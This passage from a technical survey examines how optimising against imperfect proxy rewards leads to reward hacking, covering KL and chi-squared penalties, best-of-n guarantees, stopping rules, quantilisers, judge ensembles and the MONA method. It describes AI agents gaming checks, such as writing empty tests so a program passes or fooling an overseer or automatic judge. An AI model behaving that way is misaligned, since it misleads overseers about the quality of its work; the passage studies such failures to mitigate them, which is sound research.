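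For the language model, the evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weak. Its advantage was 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. Using either penalty rather than none made a much larger difference, mainly by preventing harm. The unpenalised policy lost seven points relative to the reference policy, while the penalised policies gained only about half a point.

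All these figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. Developers who rely on a proxy usually can't measure the true reward that freely.

### A guarantee for best-of-n

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked how bad the outcome could be for a given policy if the true reward were the worst one that still had correlation $r$ with the proxy. The answer gives a sharper bound. In standard deviations of the outcome,

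$$\text{gain} \ \ge\ r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The policy's change can be pictured as an arrow of length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Its component along the proxy has length $m$, so by Pythagoras' theorem the component at right angles to the proxy has length $\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$. The true reward is $r$ times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with the proxy, which has weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the worst case, this uncorrelated part points in the opposite direction to the arrow's perpendicular component.

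Because this is the exact worst case, it is never below Laidlaw's bound. But both are positive exactly when $m > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they rule out reward hacking for the same policies.

The bound also applies to best-of-n, which has no explicit penalty. The following figures are a calculation from the bound, not a result in the paper. Best-of-n makes a candidate that outscores a fraction $u$ of reference answers $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the square of that ratio over all $u$ and subtracting 1 gives

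$$\chi^2 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

If the proxy is normal, $m$ is $m_n$, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table uses r = 0.7, and its last column shows the average gain if outcome and error are instead normal and independent.

| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Guaranteed gain | Gain with independent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
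| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −2.9 | 1.76 |

The guarantee peaks at three or four draws and disappears at twelve. If the error is independent and the correlation is about the same, the outcome keeps rising, as in the earlier example. A searcher therefore cannot tell from the correlation alone whether best-of-100 will gain 1.8 standard deviations or lose 2.9.

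The worst case for n = 100 is a true reward that collapses among roughly the top 1% of proxy scores. Those candidates are too rare under the reference policy to affect the correlation much, but best-of-100 usually picks one of them. A real proxy is unlikely to fail in exactly this way, so −2.9 is the worst possible value rather than a forecast. A better proxy extends the guarantee, but slowly. The guarantee holds up to just under 60 draws at a correlation of 0.9 and a little over 1,000 at 0.99.

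The calculation also shows a weakness of KL divergence as a measure of safety. A KL-penalised policy with the same proxy gain as best-of-4 shifts the normal scores upward by 1.03. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.53 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for best-of-4, yet its guaranteed gain is 0.07, compared with 0.38. Best-of-4 can make an answer at most four times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the exponential tilt of the KL-penalised policy has no such limit.

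Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the worst-case return directly. These policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw's method, which is partly expected because the new method optimises that measure. They also remained competitive on the true reward. A more practical finding was that Laidlaw's original set-up gave too little training to the second network, which estimates chi-squared divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. As a result, some policies still reached situations that the reference policy never did, where neither bound applies. Training the network longer reduced this. The correlation $r$ remains a guess in any real application, and Liu and colleagues used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

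### Choosing a reference for prompt search

When training changes a model's answers, the model's policy before training is an obvious reference. An adversarial prompt search changes prompts instead, and prompts have no single natural starting distribution to use as a reference.

One possible reference policy is the distribution of prompts that ordinary users write. A searcher can approximate this distribution with a language model and penalise prompts to which the model assigns low probability. *ASTPrompter* (2024) reports that optimising an automated tester only for toxic answers pushes it toward less probable text, and therefore includes prompt probability in the objective.

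Alternatively, before looking at any proxy scores, the searcher can make a fixed ranking of the same candidates by something that the search does not optimise, such as how clearly each prompt states its request. At each step, the search then either chooses only from the top of the ranking or subtracts a penalty that grows with a candidate's rank. Wang and colleagues describe a similar idea for answers, a variant of best-of-n that considers both the proxy score and closeness to the reference policy. A ranking is easier to make than a probability distribution, but it doesn't support bounds like those above, which depend on how much more likely each candidate has become.

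Laidlaw's argument suggests that the reference should be a distribution on which somebody has compared the proxy with the outcome. If people have checked a judge only on answers to plainly worded requests, the reference should be plainly worded requests. Other prompts, even ones that look natural, may produce answers that the judge scores wrongly. There are few experiments on this question. In Xiao's small study, anchoring the choice of candidates to a reference helped less than looking ahead.

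Staying near a reference also has a drawback, which is larger for prompt search than for training. A developer training a chatbot wants good typical behaviour and loses little if the model never produces some strange answer, whereas a developer looking for failures often wants the strange cases.

Suppose a model fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million ordinary prompts. A thousand prompts drawn from the reference would contain 0.001 of them on average. They could make up at most about 95 in a thousand tries if the search were limited to a KL divergence of 1 nat, and about one in a thousand if it were limited to a chi-squared divergence of 1. The two limits are in different units, so the comparison is only illustrative. Chi-squared divergence protects against rare misjudged candidates by heavily penalising a search that concentrates on any rare candidates, including the failures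 that the developer hopes to find.

Drawing more prompts from the reference policy is a slow substitute. The best of $n$ normal draws averages at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, a limit that *From Curiosity to Caution* applies to a searcher with a perfect score. For the best draw to average 5 standard deviations above the mean, the searcher would need at least 268,000 draws.

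A weak reference causes a similar problem in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that a policy held close to a poor reference stays poor, while a looser penalty lets it exploit the proxy again. The pandemic results may be an example, since the chi-squared penalty on states and actions produced only 11% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, compared with about 85% for traffic and glucose.

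The right penalty strength for a prompt search therefore depends on how the results will be used. A developer estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a failure needs prompts close to the ones that users write, so a strong penalty excludes little of value. An attacker has no reason to stay near ordinary prompts, so a search that stays near them will underestimate what an attacker can find. A weak penalty may be better for studying attacks, even though it produces more false positives, because a reader can discard those but cannot examine failures that the search never reached.

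## Stopping rules, independent checks and longer horizons

A searcher who doesn't want to stay close to a reference policy can stop earlier, select less greedily, improve the score or change how far ahead they look. Most of these remedies require measuring the outcome at least occasionally.

### Measuring the outcome to choose a search length

The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome on a small sample at several search lengths and use the length with the best result. If readers rate 100 answers at each of five lengths on a scale from 0 to 100, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 20, each average has a standard error of 2.

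| Draws (n) | Average proxy score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 57 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 61 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 60 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 54 |

The searcher should choose 16 draws, even though the proxy score is highest at 256. The ratings are too noisy to show whether 16 or 64 is better, and confirming a one-point difference would take about 3,200 ratings at each length. Collecting that many isn't worthwhile, because the wrong choice would lower the result by only a point and 16 draws take less compute. The average of 61 is probably a little too high because it is the highest of five noisy averages, so the searcher should collect new ratings at n = 16 and report those.

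Best-of-n needs even fewer ratings, because one sample can serve for every n. Khalaf and colleagues give each answer a rank $u$, the share of the reference policy's answers that the proxy scores lower. If $g(u)$ is the average outcome at rank $u$, the outcome of best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates $g$ from answers with both proxy and true scores, then finds the $n$ at which $V$ stops rising. For example, suppose the outcome equals the rank up to 0.95 and is zero for the top 5% of answers, which the proxy overrates. Then $V(n) = 0.95^{n+1}\,n/(n+1)$, which rises from 0.45 at one draw to 0.62 at four and falls to 0.07 at 50.

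The method is weakest for long searches. About 63% of best-of-1,000 winners come from the top thousandth of the proxy's ranking, but a random sample of 1,000 rated answers contains only one answer from that range on average. A searcher should therefore rate extra answers from the top of the ranking and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

### When the first decline is not the last word

Stopping at the first decline is safe only if the outcome never recovers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the average outcome rises with proxy rank up to some point and falls after it, then once one more draw fails to improve the outcome, no later draw will improve it either.

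Khalaf and colleagues state a similar theorem for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose an answer has outcome 1 if its rank is between 0.6 and 0.8 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The expected outcome of best-of-n rises to 0.30 at three draws, drops to 0.03 at about 24 and climbs to 0.63 at 1,000. A searcher who stopped at the first decline would get less than half the expected outcome of a search that continued to 1,000 draws.

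Mixing prompts can produce such a curve even if each prompt has a single peak. *Whether or Where?* gives the example of easy prompts that peak early and hard ones that peak late, and recommends a separate curve for each group. Yano and colleagues found that their stopping rule could do harm when wrong answers scored higher on average but right answers' scores varied more. They made the rule act only when the average scores of right and wrong answers differed by at least 1.0. That left 0.40% of problems at risk of a harmful stop, and the rule could still act on 57% of the cases where it might prevent a decline.

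Some stopping rules are instead meant to save computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) presents a rule that stops sampling when another draw is no longer worth the computation, using the 99th percentile of proxy scores as its benchmark for a good answer. If the proxy overrates the answers it scores in the top 5%, a rule like this can save computation and still select a bad answer.

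### A geometric stopping rule

In reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so readers would have to rate new answers at every checkpoint. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule that needs no outcome measurements during training, only an upper limit on how far the proxy and the true reward disagree.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by a list $\eta$ of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and the angle between two reward functions measures how much they disagree. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves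 straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is below 90°. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Let $\theta$ be the largest plausible angle between proxy and true reward, and $\varphi$ the angle between the next step and the proxy. The true reward may lie on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ to the step. If that exceeds 90°, the step could do harm. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, or in terms of measurable quantities,

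$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\;\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert,$$

where $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is a policy's total proxy reward and $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's direction within the space of achievable lists. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

If $\theta = 30°$, then $\sin\theta = 0.5$. A first face deflects training by 50°, and training continues because cos 50° is 0.64, which is above 0.5. A second face deflects it by 70°, and training stops because cos 70° is only 0.34. In the worst case, the true reward is 100° from that last step and would have fallen by 0.17 per unit of movement, but it could be as close as 40°, in which case it would have risen by 0.77.

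Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems. Without the stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The rule prevented every such fall, but its caution meant that between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

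If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the rule may give no protection. It also requires the frequencies in $\eta$, which a computer can calculate for a few hundred situations. For a language model, every possible text is a situation, so a developer would have to estimate the frequencies from sampled runs. Karwowski and colleagues warn that this can be resource-intensive and noisy.

### Choosing at random from the best

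As an alternative to stopping early, a searcher can avoid choosing the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her "quantiliser" ranks actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take.

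The method comes with a simple guarantee. Let $D(a)$ be the reference probability of action $a$. The quantiliser spreads its choices over a fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, so it picks $a$ with probability $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If each action does some harm $c(a) \ge 0$ that the proxy ignores, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

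If one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 1% picks a disastrous one at most 1% of the time. A maximiser would pick a disastrous action every time if that action had the top score.

Best-of-n has the same kind of bound, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. With normally distributed scores, best-of-10 raises the proxy score by 1.54 standard deviations on average, while a quantiliser with q = 10% raises it by 1.75 under the same limit on harm. A searcher can stay within this limit by drawing 1,000 answers, keeping the 100 with the highest scores and returning one at random. This makes no answer more than ten times as likely, whereas best-of-1,000 could make an answer up to 1,000 times as likely.

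MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The factor $1/q$ applies at every decision, so an agent that quantilises ten successive actions with q = 10% can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it was under the reference. The guarantee holds for whole plans only if the agent ranks and draws whole plans.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the further condition that the proxy never understates an action's value by more than a fixed amount. Without this limit, the proxy may greatly underrate some ordinary actions and greatly overrate others, so that the errors cancel in the reference's average. A quantiliser might then keep only the overrated actions. Carey proves that when the proxy's errors have no limit in either direction, imitating the reference has the best guarantee.

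His experiments used three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving ahead. Quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Its data came from 380 human games, so the top 1% would be about four games. A quantiliser has to learn from the rare successes in its reference data, and a small sample may contain too few of them.

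### Tuning how greedily a search selects

Several newer methods let users adjust the strength of selection without retraining the model. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ the method is ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for fixed λ, the distribution of chosen answers approaches the KL-penalised policy with β = 1/λ as n grows, at a rate proportional to 1/n. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes another method in which extra computation only brings the samples closer to a fixed target distribution.

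A fixed target helps only if λ is well chosen. In the earlier example with three replies, soft best-of-n with λ = 2 would approach a policy that flatters 54% of the time, which is worse than not searching. So λ, like n, needs to be calibrated against the outcome. Khalaf and colleagues did this with 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy they had made misleading for the top 5%. From about 50 draws onward, the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. They also propose drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution, which leaves only one number to tune and comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalised policy when proxy scores are uniform.

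*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, whose chi-squared method also separates selection strength from search length, explains why one number can't do both jobs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, and $C$ a measure of how rare good answers are there (one plus the chi-squared divergence of a good policy). With outcomes between 0 and 1, and without constants and logarithms, the paper's limit on how far best-of-n falls short of that good policy is

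$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

More draws shrink the first term because they are more likely to include a good answer. They also enlarge the second term because they are more likely to include a badly overrated one. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is smallest at about 159 draws, where it is 0.19. At 10,000 draws it reaches 1, and a limit that high guarantees nothing. The corresponding limit for the chi-squared method is $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or about 0.03, and it doesn't grow with the number of draws.

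These are limits on the loss, not forecasts, and a searcher can reach the second only by setting β from $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are rarely known. In a test on school mathematics, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then declined as n grew, while the chi-squared method's accuracy did not decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-n that provably avoids reward hacking, but says it may be too conservative in practice.

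Two other methods are designed to work without outcome data. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail of proxy scores is for each prompt and selects more cautiously where it is heavy. But this adjustment depends on the scores, not on their errors. A prompt with a few truly excellent answers also has a heavy tail, and light-tailed scores can still mislead when errors depend on the outcome.

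*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) caps the reward for each token instead. Without a cap, stronger selection raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as a competitor's fell below 40%. A cap of 2 prevented this drop even at higher selection strengths, but the paper found that a cap has to be tight to work that well. The drawback is that a cap makes all rewards above it equal, including deserved ones.

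### One judge to select, another to report

Many searches use the same judge to pick a winner and to report its score. The reported score then includes the error that helped the candidate win. In the earlier table for best-of-1,000, with outcome and error equally variable, the winner scored 4.58 but its actual outcome was 2.29. A second judge with independent errors would score it 2.29 on average, because those errors did not affect the choice.

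If the two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the second judge repeats a share $\rho$ of the first judge's overstatement. At $\rho = 0.8$ it would report 4.12, so it would provide little check. Even a perfect second judge would only correct the winner's reported value to 2.29, without changing which candidate won.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested one such separation in adversarial prompt search. The selecting model had the same kind of training as the reporting judge, but on different data from the same source. The measured success rate was only modestly lower than when the reporting judge did both jobs. That could mean that the judge was rarely wrong or that the two models made the same mistakes, and it isn't possible to tell which from success rates alone. People could tell by reading a sample of the winners, and their verdicts would also supply the precision needed to correct the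 reported rate.

### Why ensembles keep their shared errors

A searcher can improve the selection itself by averaging several judges. Write judge $i$'s score as $V + S + e_i$, where $V$ is the outcome, $S$ an error that all the judges share and $e_i$ the judge's own error. For any weights $w_i$, the combined score is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(V + S + e_i) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)(V+S) + \sum_i w_i e_i.$$

Averaging shrinks the last term, because independent errors partly cancel. But $V$ and $S$ always have the same coefficient, so no choice of weights can reduce one without reducing the other.

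The next table again uses best-of-1,000. The outcome and each judge's total error have variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5 means half of the error variance is shared.

| Scorer | Error variance | Winner's outcome | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Four judges, independent errors | 0.25 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.54 | 1.59 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

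In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) derive the same ceiling on the accuracy of correlated judges for yes-or-no questions. If each judge is right 84% of the time, four independent judges reach 98% under their formula, while any number of half-correlated judges can't exceed 92%. They also set the judges' weights using a small number of questions with known answers, and allow negative weights, so that a judge that is usually wrong counts against the answers it favours. This makes better use of the differences between judges, but it can't remove an error they all share.

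A pessimistic score goes further and penalises disagreement, for example by taking the lowest score in the ensemble. Suppose four judges give a flattering essay 10, 4, 4 and 4, and all give a sober essay 5. The flattering essay has the higher average (5.5 to 5) but the lower minimum (4 to 5), so the pessimistic score ranks the sober essay first. Pessimism therefore helps when an essay fools only one judge. If the flattering essay fools all four, they might each give it 8, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Taking the lowest score would then rank it above an excellent essay with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 6, which one judge marked too harshly.

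A searcher can try to reduce shared errors by combining judges from different developers or by adding another kind of evidence, such as running a program instead of only reading it. Different judges can still make the same errors, as the near-unanimous mistakes in *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed.

### Teaching the proxy what the search found

If a search keeps finding answers that the proxy overrates, people can label those answers and the developer can retrain the proxy on them. Unlike enlarging an ensemble, retraining can remove an error that all the members share, because the labels come from outside the ensemble. The iterated training experiments showed that retraining can narrow the gap between proxy and outcome without closing it.

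Each round covers only the flaws the search has found so far. If a flaw appears in 1% of the winners, a sample of 100 labelled winners misses it 37% of the time. Once the retrained proxy stops rewarding the common flaws, the next search is more likely to favour the rare one. The labels also have to stay independent of the proxy to avoid the shared blind spots that the survey by Wang and colleagues describes, which can easily arise when a judge labels its own training data.

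Labels are most useful at the point in training where the plausible true rewards imply different next steps. Karwowski and colleagues suggest finding this point with their geometric rule. The developer could then ask for more information about the true reward, narrow the possible angle between it and the proxy, and continue training instead of stopping.

### Looking further ahead, or only one step

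The mathematician who kept the three-line limit missed the better wording because she compared only current scores. She could have estimated how well each wording would score after further edits by trying some and scoring the results. With 20 candidates and ten trial continuations of each, that takes 200 extra scores at every step. Ranking candidates by their best continuation also adds another round of selection for scores that are too high by chance. Averaging over continuations is safer, though it understates what a careful search could reach.

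Lookahead relies on an accurate final score. If the score is inaccurate, looking further ahead helps a search find plans whose early steps exist only to inflate a later score. Karwowski and colleagues report that true reward fell less when agents were trained to be short-sighted.

In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors proposed a method built on this idea, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good step in the long run. Later events in the run therefore don't change the credit for earlier actions.

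Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns a point if the program passes.

| First step | Chance of passing | Overseer's rating | Chance that the program works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 60% | 0.8 | 55% |
| Empty tests | 100% | 0.1 | 20% |

Ordinary training reinforces writing empty tests because they earn the later point more often. Under MONA, that point gives the agent no reason to write empty tests, so it learns to write thorough ones. The overseer has to recognise good tests but doesn't have to foresee that the agent might write empty ones.

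MONA thus combines a long-horizon score with short-horizon optimisation. Scoring only the opening words of an answer has neither advantage, because it shortens the score's own horizon. But MONA cannot stop an agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. It also loses any good plan whose first step the overseer doesn't recognise as useful, such as one that starts with an odd-looking move that helps only 20 moves later.

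The choice between lookahead and MONA depends on whether the final check or the judgement of individual steps is more reliable. Lookahead suits a search for formal proofs, because the final check is very hard to fool and even experts may misjudge the value of intermediate steps. MONA is a better fit for an agent that can edit its own tests or access its scorer, provided someone can tell a sensible step from a bad one. In adversarial prompt search, lookahead makes sense if people read the final answers. If an automatic judge makes the final decision, looking further ahead may only make the search better at finding that judge's mistakes.
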